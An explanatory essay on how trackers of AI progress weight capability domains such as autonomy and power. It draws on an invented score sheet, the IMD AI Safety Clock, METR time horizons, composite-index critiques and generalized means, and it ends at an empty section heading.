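# Weighting indicators of AI progress unequally across capability domains

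## How AI progress is scored by event and by domain

A tracker of AI progress is a running record of developments that shows how far and how fast the field has moved. Some trackers only list developments in chronological order. Others also assign numbers to them, so the people who run these trackers have to decide how one kind of progress compares with another. For example, they have to decide whether a system that works for days without help is a bigger step than one that makes a valuable discovery under human direction. They make these comparisons by giving each kind of progress a weight. Two people who agree on every fact about a year's developments can still disagree about which mattered most because they chose different weights.

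Scoring by event and by domain works in four steps. The scorer first chooses the events. An event is a dated development in AI, such as a model release, a test result or an incident. The scorer then gives each event a score in several domains, which are separate aspects of capability (some authors call them axes or dimensions). Next, the scorer multiplies each domain's score by a weight, also known as a multiplier, which fixes how much a point in that domain counts. The last step combines the weighted scores into a single number, the total. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up, so that with two domains:

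total = (first weight × first score) + (second weight × second score)

A scorer can also stop after the second step and publish the profile, which is the list of domain scores without a total. A profile keeps the domains separate, but it doesn't show which of two events was bigger if each scores higher in a different domain.

The domains that matter most here are autonomy and power. Autonomy is how much a system does without human direction or approval. Power is how much a system's work can change in the world, whoever directs it. A system can easily have much more of one than the other. A program that sorts a user's files overnight, unattended, has some autonomy and hardly any power, while a model that answers one well-chosen question from a chemist may have a great deal of power and almost no autonomy. A scorer who lowered the chemist's model's power score because a human asked the question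 would be counting its lack of autonomy twice.

### An invented score sheet

The score sheet below is invented, and its four events are types of development rather than actual events. Each event is scored from 0 to 10 in each domain.

| Event | Autonomy | Power | Total, equal weights | Total, autonomy × 3 | Total, power × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an agent that finishes multi-day software projects unsupervised | 8 | 2 | 10 | 26 | 14 |
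| B: a model that, under human direction, finds a much cheaper industrial process | 1 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 25 |
| C: agents that run a company's data centres with some supervision | 5 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 23 |
| D: a slightly better chatbot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

In events A and C, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, rather than only answering questions. Event A scores high on autonomy because nobody supervises the work for days at a time, and low on power because one more finished software project changes little outside the firm that wanted it. Event B scores 1 on autonomy because people set the problem and use the answer, but a much cheaper process could change a whole industry.

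With equal weights, A's total is 8 + 2 = 10. Tripling the weight on autonomy raises it to 3 × 8 + 2 = 26, while tripling the weight on power instead raises it to 8 + 3 × 2 = 14. Each scheme ranks a different event first: C under equal weights, A when autonomy counts three times, and B when power does. C leads in neither domain, and under equal weights it scores only two points more than the third-ranked event. When autonomy is tripled, A leads B by 15 points. Only D has the same rank under all three schemes, coming last because no other event scores lower in either domain.

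Totals from different columns can't be compared directly, because the highest possible total is 20 under equal weights and 40 under either of the other schemes. Event A's standing relative to the other events changed when its total went from 10 to 26, but the event did not become more impressive. Its share of the whole sheet's total, which someone might use to sum up a month of progress, shifts in the same way. Event A supplies 10 of the 33 points (about 30%) under equal weights, 26 of 63 (41%) when autonomy counts three times, and 14 of 69 (20%) when power counts three times. From the same scores, a scorer who triples autonomy would describe a month in which AI systems became more independent, while one who triples power would describe a month in which they became more useful to the people directing them.

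All of this assumes that a point of autonomy and a point of power are comparable amounts, and what "three times" means depends on how the scorer defined the two scales.

### The IMD AI Safety Clock

The *AI Safety Clock*, a tracker from the Swiss business school IMD, divides AI capability into domains. IMD modelled it on the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock that shows the danger of nuclear war by how close it is to midnight. On IMD's clock, midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do significant harm. IMD uses the phrase for autonomous AI systems that operate without human oversight.

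The clock has three dimensions. Sophistication is how advanced AI is in reasoning and problem-solving, autonomy is its ability to function without human input, and execution is its ability to act on the physical world, which for IMD includes infrastructure, social networks and weapons. IMD's autonomy is close to the score sheet's, but execution is a poor match for power. The model in event B moves and builds nothing, because human engineers put the new process to work, so its execution score would be low even though its power score is 8. Its achievement would count under sophistication, if anywhere.

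IMD sets the clock using a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Researchers add material by hand, and experts interpret the results. IMD says it combines monitoring with judgement because independent assessments by people with different expertise tend to be more accurate together than any one method alone. The assessment also covers regulation, from national laws to the safety policies of AI companies. Michael Wade, who directs the IMD centre behind the clock, says that effective regulation could slow the clock or even turn it back. The same technical progress could therefore move the clock by different amounts, depending on whether governments tightened or loosened the rules.

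IMD (2024) launched the clock at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD (2025) reviewed the first year and moved the clock to 20 minutes, the largest single step so far. IMD (2026) moved it to 18 minutes in March.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Developments that IMD cited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models, early signs of agents, limited reach into the physical world |
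| December 2024 | 26 | Momentum behind open-source models, first breakthroughs with agents, ties between AI companies and defence |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap and powerful open-source models, many more autonomous agents, deregulation and weaponization |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other new models, agents deployed across whole companies, humanoid robots and an arms race |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days, agents in mainstream business software, AI in robots, infrastructure and armed forces |

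The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026.

IMD's explanations of the clock give no weights or numerical scores for the three dimensions. The 2025 article has a section headed "Weighing the impact of the three dimensions", but it describes them only in words. Readers cannot infer the weights from the clock's settings either, because at each of the four moves IMD reported advances in sophistication, autonomy and execution together, usually with changes in policy as well.

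IMD came closest to stating a weight in March 2026, when it forecast that the next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds. Its examples were agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal oversight, models that plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems, and a growing role for AI in military decisions and critical infrastructure. Most of these fall under autonomy or execution. IMD seems to expect further gains in sophistication to count for less than they did, but its forecast covers only the next move and gives no multiplier that could be applied to earlier ones.

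Weights may also fail to capture what IMD has in mind. In explaining its clock, IMD says that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses a limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans. But if three weighted scores were added together, two high scores would produce a high total whatever the third was.

### Event logs and published weights

Each reading of the clock covers several months of developments. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a log that the consultant Alan D. Thompson keeps on his own website, is instead updated event by event. Thompson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, including in the physical world. He enters each development with a date, a summary and either an overall percentage or the label "INFO", which he uses for items that do not change the percentage. The percentages are his own judgement,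 and the log is included here as an example of event-by-event scoring, not as evidence of how close AGI is.

Thompson's entries show how much a score can depend on the choice of events. Google's model Gemini 4 Argon appears three times in September and October 2026, for its release, its low rate of false answers and its use in robotics. All three entries carry the INFO label, so the repetition does not affect the percentage. A tracker that added up totals would count the same model three times.

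A single figure for AI progress conceals the scores and weights behind it. In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson raised the percentage from 84 to 88 in December 2024 for o3, a model that OpenAI built for step-by-step reasoning. The next month OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser to perform tasks, and he left the figure at 88. He may give autonomy little weight, or he may give it plenty and have thought Operator a small advance. The second view would be reasonable, since Operator scored 38.1% on a test of computer use where humans scored 72.4%. Readers can't tell from the log which explanation is right, but they could if Thompson had published both a score and a weight for autonomy.

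By September 2026 the countdown had reached 99%, and Thompson was withholding the last point until a robot could do multi-step assembly of the kind flat-pack furniture requires. That month he recorded that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had driven a real car around a course of cones, but he kept the figure at 99% because the course was slow and a person was supervising. At that stage, almost no advance outside one physical skill could change the figure, however large the advance was.

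A web search found no published tracker that scores events and applies explicit multipliers to autonomy and power, though one may exist. Single-number measures of AI capability are easier to find, but they tend to be built differently. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index fits one score per model from results on many benchmarks, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) is the nearest published scheme with unequal weights. It rates AI systems, rather than events, from 0 to 1 on ten axes. Self-revision, a system's ability to improve itself without human labelling, has a default weight of 1.5. Embodiment, the ability to act through a robot, has a default weight of 0.5, and the other eight axes, including autonomy, have a default weight of 1. Chojecki gives no reason for these weights alongside them.

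Chojecki raises each score to the power of its weight, multiplies the ten results together and takes the tenth root, because the weights sum to 10. Doubling a system's self-revision score therefore raises its index by about 11%, while doubling its autonomy score raises the index by about 7% and doubling its embodiment score by about 3.5%. For systems that exist only as software, Chojecki sets the weight for embodiment to zero and raises the weights for planning, memory and tool use to 1.25 each. He describes this as redistributing embodiment's weight of 0.5, but the three increases total 0.75.

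None of the ten axes measures power. The closest is economic throughput, the number of tasks a system completes per hour at a set quality, divided by its hourly running cost. A cheap chatbot that handles thousands of routine enquiries would score well on this axis, while the model in event B, which makes one very valuable discovery, might score badly.

Chojecki scores individual events in one part of the scheme, the calculation of self-revision. For each change that a system makes to itself, he measures the gain in capability and subtracts any gain in an unchanged copy over the same period. He then multiplies the difference by an autonomy factor between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the work of proposing, making and checking the change the system did alone. In his example, the system's score on a test rises by 0.06 and the unchanged copy's by 0.02. The difference is 0.04, so with an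 autonomy factor of 0.9 the event contributes 0.036 before scaling. If people had done all the work, the factor would be 0 and the event would contribute nothing, however large the gain. With fixed weights, by contrast, Event B comes first on the score sheet when power counts three times, even though it scores only 1 for autonomy.

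## What a weight means and how it depends on the scale

When weighted scores are added up, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their domains. If the weight on autonomy is w₁ and the weight on power is w₂, one more point of autonomy raises an event's total by w₁, which is as much as w₁ ÷ w₂ more points of power would raise it. With weights of 3 and 1, one point of autonomy is worth three points of power. Weights of 30 and 10 would give the same exchange rate and the same ranking, but every total would be ten times as large.

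Exchange rates are easier to argue about than weights because people can check them against pairs of events. Event A scores three points more than event C for autonomy (8 against 5) and four points less for power (2 against 6). Anyone who ranks A above C must value three points of autonomy more than four points of power, which makes one point of autonomy worth more than 1⅓ points of power. Someone who agrees that autonomy is the more important domain may still think that rate is too high.

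### Ravallion's criticism of hidden trade-offs

Economists have had the same argument over indices of national development. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) calls a composite index a "mashup index" if its producer is free to choose both the components and their weights because neither theory nor established practice settles them. He contrasts such indices with GDP, where market prices supply the weights on goods and services and economic theory explains why prices are a reasonable choice. Autonomy and power have no market prices, so a scorer who adds the two is building a mashup index.

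Ravallion wants index producers to reveal the exchange rate between components, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. It is how much one component must rise to keep the index unchanged after a small fall in another. He argues that without it, users can't properly assess an index and may act on trade-offs they would reject if they saw them.

Publishing the weights doesn't always meet this demand. The UN's Human Development Index gives equal weight to life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Its producers rescale and transform these figures first, so the equal weights apply to the derived scores and not to years of life or dollars. To express the tradeoff in the original units, Ravallion calculated how much annual income per person a country could lose for each extra year of life expectancy without changing its index. The amount ranged from $0.50 in Zimbabwe to almost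 $9,000 in the richest countries.

The gap is so wide partly because the 2010 version of the index multiplies its components. Where income is very low, even a large gain in life expectancy hardly changes the result. Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to match the index value of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the country with the next-lowest figure. Ravallion thinks the index's producers did this inadvertently, because they had never examined the trade-offs.

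Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, from the team that produced the 2010 index, objected that the index isn't a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't reflect values. Ravallion replied that he claimed only that the trade-offs show what one component is worth relative to another within the index. His reply seems right, and it applies to trackers too. The order of events A and C depends on the exchange rate even if the scorer regards the total as a rough summary that nobody should try to maximise.

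The scores on the score sheet are also derived. Event A's 8 for autonomy stands for days of unsupervised work, and event B's 8 for power stands for a large fall in an industry's costs. A scorer who publishes "autonomy × 3" has disclosed the exchange rate between points on different axes. The rate between days of unsupervised work and money saved also depends on the rules for awarding points, which the scorer may never have written down. Chojecki multiplies the axes in his ten-axis index, so even the rate between points on two axes changes with the system's scores on both.

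### The same multiplier on a different scale

Suppose the scorer doubles the weight on autonomy. Event A's total becomes 2 × 8 + 2 = 18 and event C's becomes 2 × 5 + 6 = 16, so A comes first. A colleague scores autonomy from 0 to 5 instead, which halves every autonomy score. With the same events and the same multiplier, C now leads A by 11 to 10.

| Event | Autonomy from 0 to 10, × 2, plus power | Autonomy from 0 to 5, × 2, plus power |
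|---|---|---|
| A | 16 + 2 = 18 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| B | 2 + 8 = 10 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| C | 10 + 6 = 16 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| D | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The totals in the last column match those that equal weights gave on the original scale, because doubling the weight cancels out halving the scores. The colleague would need a weight of 4 to get the first ranking back. A weight of 2 therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale of the scores it multiplies.

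### METR's time horizons

A scorer can correct for an even stretch of a scale by changing the weight, but no weight can correct for a difference in shape between two scales. Real measurements of AI can be expressed on scales of very different shapes. In January, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a table of AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

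To find the horizon, METR gives each model several attempts at each of 228 tasks and records success or failure. It then fits an S-shaped curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero, so the probability of success is 50%. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task a quarter as long as its horizon.

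The January table put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Whether progress was speeding up or slowing down between these models depends on the unit:

| Step | Increase in minutes | Increase in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 260 | 2.4 |

The step to Opus 4.5 is about 4.6 times as large as the step to Sonnet when measured in minutes, but smaller when measured in doublings.

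Suppose a scorer converts these horizons into scores from 0 to 10, with GPT-4 at 0 and Opus 4.5 at 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scores 1.8 if the scorer counts minutes and 6.3 if the scorer counts doublings. No single multiplier converts one set of scores into the other, because they match at both ends and differ only in between. If the domain has a weight of three, the choice of unit changes Sonnet's total by more than 13 points, which is more than any event's total on the score sheet under equal weights.

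METR's formula uses the logarithm of task length, which favours counting in doublings, and METR also describes progress by how long the horizon takes to double. But a good fit between a curve and test results doesn't show that every doubling matters equally. A firm that wants to know how much work it can hand over might reasonably count hours. On that scale, recent models are far ahead of all earlier ones. METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, about 400 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's. That gain is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, and equals about 1.2 doublings.

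The horizon is also an imperfect measure of autonomy. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, METR warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Using the horizon as an autonomy score assumes that harder tasks mean more independence, but a person could closely supervise a model through a very hard task.

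In March, METR (2026) explained that it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The contrast between minutes and doublings still holds after the correction. Even a full 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, which is 196 minutes, or 2.1 doublings, above Sonnet's 60.

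The tasks are a bigger source of uncertainty than the curve. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. The tracker carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

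Changing the set of tasks can even change the relative size of past advances. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 for the January table, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented these newer evaluations in November. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The technology writer Naam,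 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon measures performance on benchmarks and that forecasts built on it greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Naam's evidence is data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. If Naam is right, the unit is a problem even within one domain, because an hour of a tidy test task and an hour of real research are different amounts of capability.

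### Effective weight

The events in a tracker also affect how much each domain matters, because a domain in which they all score about the same can't do much to separate them, whatever its weight. A domain's effective weight is the share of the variation in the total that comes from that domain:

effective weight = covariance of the weighted domain score with the total ÷ variance of the total

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means, and it is positive when the quantities tend to be high together. The effective weights always add up to 100%, because the total is the sum of the weighted scores.

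On the score sheet with equal weights, the mean is 3.75 for autonomy, 4.5 for power and 8.25 for the total. Subtracting each mean from the scores gives the distances in the table below.

| Event | Autonomy distance | Power distance | Total distance | Autonomy × total | Power × total | Total squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.25 | −2.5 | 1.75 | 7.44 | −4.38 | 3.06 |
| B | −2.75 | 3.5 | 0.75 | −2.06 | 2.63 | 0.56 |
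| C | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3.44 | 4.13 | 7.56 |
| D | −2.75 | −2.5 | −5.25 | 14.44 | 13.13 | 27.56 |
| Sum, before rounding | | | | 23.25 | 15.5 | 38.75 |

Dividing each sum by four gives the covariances and the variance, but the fours cancel, so autonomy's effective weight is 23.25 ÷ 38.75 = 60%, and power's is 15.5 ÷ 38.75 = 40%. The scorer gave the domains equal weights, but autonomy accounts for more of the variation because the four events differ more in autonomy than in power. Citing earlier work by the measurement theorist Brennan, Reynolds (2026) makes the general point in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that components with different variances and covariances can contribute unequally even when their nominal weights are equal.

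Unequal weighting widens the gap between stated and effective weights. Tripling autonomy's weight gives it a stated share of 75%, but on the score sheet its effective weight is 103% and power's is −3%. The negative figure means that events with higher totals tend to have lower power scores. Tripling power's weight instead gives power an effective weight of 99.9%. Tripling a domain's scores multiplies their variance by nine, so a multiplier of 3 can nearly remove the other domain's influence on the variation in totals.

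Effective weights also depend heavily on which events are in the set. Event D supplies most of both sums in the table because it scores low in both domains and its total is far below the mean. If the scorer decides that D, a slightly better chatbot, isn't worth logging, autonomy's effective weight under equal stated weights rises to 200% and power's falls to −100%. This happens because A, B and C have nearly the same totals, which leaves little variation to divide between the domains, and their power scores tend to fall as their totals rise. Four events are too few to give stable figures, but even in a longer log, effective weights would shift somewhat as new events were added, even if the multipliers stayed the same.

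A scorer could make the effective weights on this sheet equal by multiplying autonomy by about 0.88, but it isn't obvious that anyone should. The events do differ more in autonomy, and a reader might want the total to reflect that. Effective weight is more useful for checking how a scorer describes the scheme. For example, a scorer who calls it "balanced" because the multipliers are equal is describing only the multipliers.

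### Commensurability and ranges

All of these calculations assume that points of autonomy can meaningfully be added to points of power. Commensurability is the condition that a point in one domain can be meaningfully compared with a point in another. For Reynolds, it requires that differences in the component scores have a common interpretation. Putting the scores on the same numerical range doesn't provide one. A rise of 0.05 in a legal score may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise of 0.05 in a quantitative score, even if both scales run from 0 to 1. The two domains of the score sheet both run from 0 to 10 only because its designer chose that range for each.

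Reynolds applies this rule in an invented example of a law firm testing an AI research assistant. The firm records how many of the assistant's memos contain defects and how many minutes lawyers spend reviewing the memos. It keeps the two measures separate because they have no common scale, and compares them only when deciding how to use the assistant. Reynolds treats compensation as a separate question, which is whether a high score in one domain should make up for a low score in another.

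Reynolds says that even where people accept a trade-off, the weights are "range-dependent preferences" and not measures of importance that hold in every context. The idea comes from the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa. Someone looking for a flat may believe that rent matters more than the journey to work, but if the rents are all within £10 of each other, the journey will decide the choice. How much each factor matters depends on how much the flats differ in it.

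The same goes for "autonomy is three times as important as power". On the score sheet, autonomy runs from 1 to 8 and power from 2 to 8. Suppose the scorer means that going from the lowest to the highest score in autonomy matters three times as much as doing so in power. Seven points of autonomy are then worth three times six points of power, so the exchange rate is 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6 points of power per point of autonomy. If next year's events run only from 6 to 8 in autonomy, with the same range in power, the rate becomes 18 ÷ 2 = 9. A scorer who kept the multiplier at 3 throughout would have meant something different each year. In swing weighting, a method for obtaining weights from people, the interviewer asks directly about these steps from lowest to highest.

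### Whether capability has a scale at all

A broader objection is that no good scale for general capability exists. Comparing weighted totals normally requires an interval scale in each domain, where a one-point step is the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. Statements about shares also require a true zero. Adding 10 to every autonomy score would leave the ranking and the gaps on the score sheet unchanged, but under equal weights it would cut event A's share of the sheet's total from 30% to 27%.

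Most measures of AI capability don't clearly meet even the weaker requirement. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 30%, and going from 90% to 100% may not take the same improvement as going from 30% to 40%. Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the size of the gaps between models depends partly on the curve that Epoch assumes between a model's capability and its score on a test, and other curves could fit the results about as well. The evidence usually supports only a ranking of models.

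Knowing the order of events within each domain is not enough to rank most of the events on the score sheet overall. In the power domain, B scores 8, C scores 6, and A and D score 2. If only that order is reliable, the scorer could equally have given C a 4. With equal weights, C's total would then be 9 instead of 11, and A would come first with 10. Only D is certain to keep its place, which is last, under every rescoring that preserves the order within each domain.

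METR's figures suggest that this objection is too strong when applied to a particular quantity rather than to capability in general. Human working time has a true zero and equal units, so each hour counts equally for anyone interested in labour saved. Using hours to measure something broader is harder to justify. METR's tracker reports that horizons differ greatly between domains, so the same number of hours in software engineering and in another field can reflect quite different levels of skill relative to other AI systems.

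### What a defender of weights can reply

*Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) tries to meet Ravallion's demand. It builds an index of countries' productive capacity by multiplying population, human capital and a factor for AI. The factor is 1 + (opportunity × governance), where opportunity covers digital infrastructure and innovation, governance covers regulation and ethics, and both run from 0 to 1. Shin publishes this formula so that anyone can work out the trade-off before scoring a country. For example, raising opportunity by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the factor if governance is 0.9, but only 0.02 if governance is 0.2. Shin also reports the components alongside the index and recalculates the results under other weightings.

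This removes the secrecy that Ravallion complained about, but he also asked whether the trade-offs were defensible, and disclosing them doesn't show that they are. Shin searched data from 144 countries for evidence that opportunity and governance reinforce each other's effect on income, and found no statistical support. Shin keeps the multiplication as a planning rule without claiming that economies work that way.

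A defender can also say that weights don't need a natural unit common to both domains, because people compare unlike things whenever they have to choose between them. A regulator with one team of inspectors must decide whether to send it to the firm with the unsupervised agent in event A or the one with the new industrial process in event B, and calling the events incommensurable doesn't help with that decision. On this view, an exchange rate is a judgement about what matters for a given decision, and a scorer can defend it as one. Reynolds allows for this, agreeing that such models can represent trade-offs people accept. But the total then measures importance to that regulator rather than how far AI has come, and an investor with the same score sheet could justifiably use a different rate.

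The best defense against doubts about the scales is that a ranking may need much less precision than the scores suggest. With equal weights and the other scores fixed, event C ranks first for any power score above 5. The scorer who gave it a 6 therefore only has to show that C's power lies more than halfway up a scale whose levels other people can inspect, not that it is exactly three-quarters of B's.

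## Whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another

A weight's effect depends on the rule that combines the scores. In a weighted sum, a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another, however low. Changing the weights changes how large a gain in one domain is needed to offset a loss in the other, but no pair of positive weights can make some ability in both domains a requirement.

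Whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another depends on what the total is for. Reynolds thinks it may in a purely descriptive index, but not in a use with a bottleneck or a red line. At the invented law firm, a research assistant's skill with numbers doesn't make up for a citation that nobody can trace. Reynolds adds that evidence about the assistant can't settle whether to treat such a citation as a red line, because that is a choice about which errors the firm will accept in return for other gains.

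### Generalized means

The generalized means are a family of formulas that run from full compensation to none. For the two domains of the score sheet, the formula is:

total = (w₁ × autonomyᵖ + w₂ × powerᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and the exponent p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary weighted average, which ranks events as a weighted sum does. As p falls, the lower score counts for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, autonomy^w₁ × power^w₂. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the weighted average of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lower of the two scores, regardless of the weights.

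| Event (autonomy, power) | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 2) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2 |
| B (1, 8) | 4.50 | 2.83 | 1.78 | 1 |
| C (5, 6) | 5.50 | 5.48 | 5.45 | 5 |
| D (1, 2) | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1 |

These figures use equal weights. Event C's total hardly changes from left to right because its two scores are close together, while event B loses most of its total. Taking the minimum gives a discovery that could change an industry the same rank as a slightly better chatbot.

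Unequal weights don't always reverse this. The next table compares the weighted sums with weighted geometric means, using weights of ¾ and ¼ for a ratio of 3 to 1.

| Event | Power × 3, sum | Power 3 to 1, geometric | Autonomy × 3, sum | Autonomy 3 to 1, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2.83 | 26 | 5.66 |
| B | 25 | 4.76 | 11 | 1.68 |
| C | 23 | 5.73 | 21 | 5.23 |
| D | 7 | 1.68 | 5 | 1.19 |

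When power has three times the weight of autonomy, B wins under the sum but C wins under the geometric mean. This is because a sum compares scores by their differences, while a geometric mean compares them by their ratios. C's autonomy score is five times B's, but B's power score is only a third higher than C's. B overtakes C in the sum once power has more than twice the weight of autonomy, but in the geometric mean it needs about 5.6 times the weight. Event A keeps its lead when autonomy has the larger weight, though the lead is smaller than before.

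The geometric mean also has the practical advantage that a colleague who scores autonomy from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10 would get the same ranking with the same weights, because halving every autonomy score multiplies every total by the same number. But adding a constant to every autonomy score can change the ranking, which never happens with a weighted sum. For example, with power weighted 3 to 1, adding 2 to every autonomy score would put B ahead of C by 6.26 to 6.24.

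### Chojecki's index and the problem of zeros

Chojecki chose a weighted geometric mean for his ten-axis index because he wanted lopsided systems to score badly. A zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. He also proposes an optional further penalty for uneven systems, which multiplies the index by the square root of the lowest axis score divided by the median.

The two lowest levels of his scale are fixed office automation and language-model agents that handle bounded tasks, and he gives both a self-revision score of 0. Every system at either level therefore has an index of zero, so the index can't rank a capable agent above a simple script.

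A system can also score zero on an axis where it has some ability. Chojecki suggests starting each axis at the performance of a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned language model working alone. A system that only matches the baseline on one axis would score zero there, and so zero overall. How often this would happen is unknown, because Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic numbers and doesn't score any real systems.

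### Fourati's recalculation

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies generalized means to real models' scores from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares models with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains and weights them equally. Fourati objects that a plain average can make a system look general even if it fails completely at something essential, such as memory.

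Fourati first replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number, since the geometric mean would otherwise be zero and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati then calculates the generalized mean for exponents from −1 to 1 and averages the results by dividing the area under their curve by the width of the range.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 27 | 58 |
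| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's plain average is 57 in *A Definition of AGI* and 58 in Fourati's table. The model scored 100 in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 0 in long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 0 in four domains: reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing.

GPT-5's single zero accounts for most of its fall. The geometric mean of its other nine scores is about 59, and including the zero cuts it to 16. A system that matched educated adults in nine domains and scored zero in the tenth would have a geometric mean of only about 25, although its plain average would be 90. Fourati also found that raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 increased the measure substantially. That change lifts the geometric mean from 16 to about 55 but adds only three points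 to the plain average.

The size of these effects depends on the number that replaces zero. Fourati sets it at 0.000001 and describes it as a minimal detectable competence. The published results fit a scale from 0 to 1, on which this is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, far finer than any test of these abilities could detect. If the floor were one percentage point, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 instead of 16, and its final score about 36 instead of 24. (Both figures take its working-memory score as 50, the value that makes the plain average 58.)

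The final score also depends on the range of exponents. GPT-5 averages only about 1 for exponents between −1 and 0, so including that half of the range nearly halves its score, which would have been about 46 if averaged only from 0 to 1. Fourati defends the wider range as a moderate one that allows for strict rules without letting them dominate. That aim is reasonable, but when a profile contains a zero, including the negative exponents does little except lower the score.

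Fourati regards even 24 as optimistic, because each domain score is an average of smaller tests. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19 if weighted geometric means are used inside the domains as well. Its score for hearing falls from 60 to about 1, despite full marks for speech recognition, because it scored zero for phonetics, rhythm and music. These drops could equally be an argument against the method, because some part of a domain is more likely to score zero the more finely a tester divides it. Two testers with the same results could therefore reach very different totals by grouping them differently.

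### Whether other benchmarks support the measure

Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that its results are close to scores on two difficult benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, nearer to the measure's 24 than to 58. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, Fourati gives GPT-4 a score of about 6%, close to the measure's 7.

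The second comparison is weaker than it looks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports the score of 6.0 for GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 of 2023. The score is also a harmonic mean, calculated after adding one percentage point to every task's accuracy to deal with zeros. GPT-4o's plain average across the questions was 22.3%, not far from GPT-4's plain average of 27. The two low figures therefore match partly because both come from rules that give low scores extra influence.

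Fourati's appendix weakens the comparison with ARC-AGI-2. It applies the measure to 17 benchmarks and gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a score of 67, although the model scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17. Because none of the model's scores was zero, the new measure differed little from its plain average of about 72. There is also no particular reason why a percentage of adult ability should equal a percentage of puzzles solved. Agreement would be better evidence if the measure predicted the rankings of many models on tests not used to calculate it.

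### Separate thresholds

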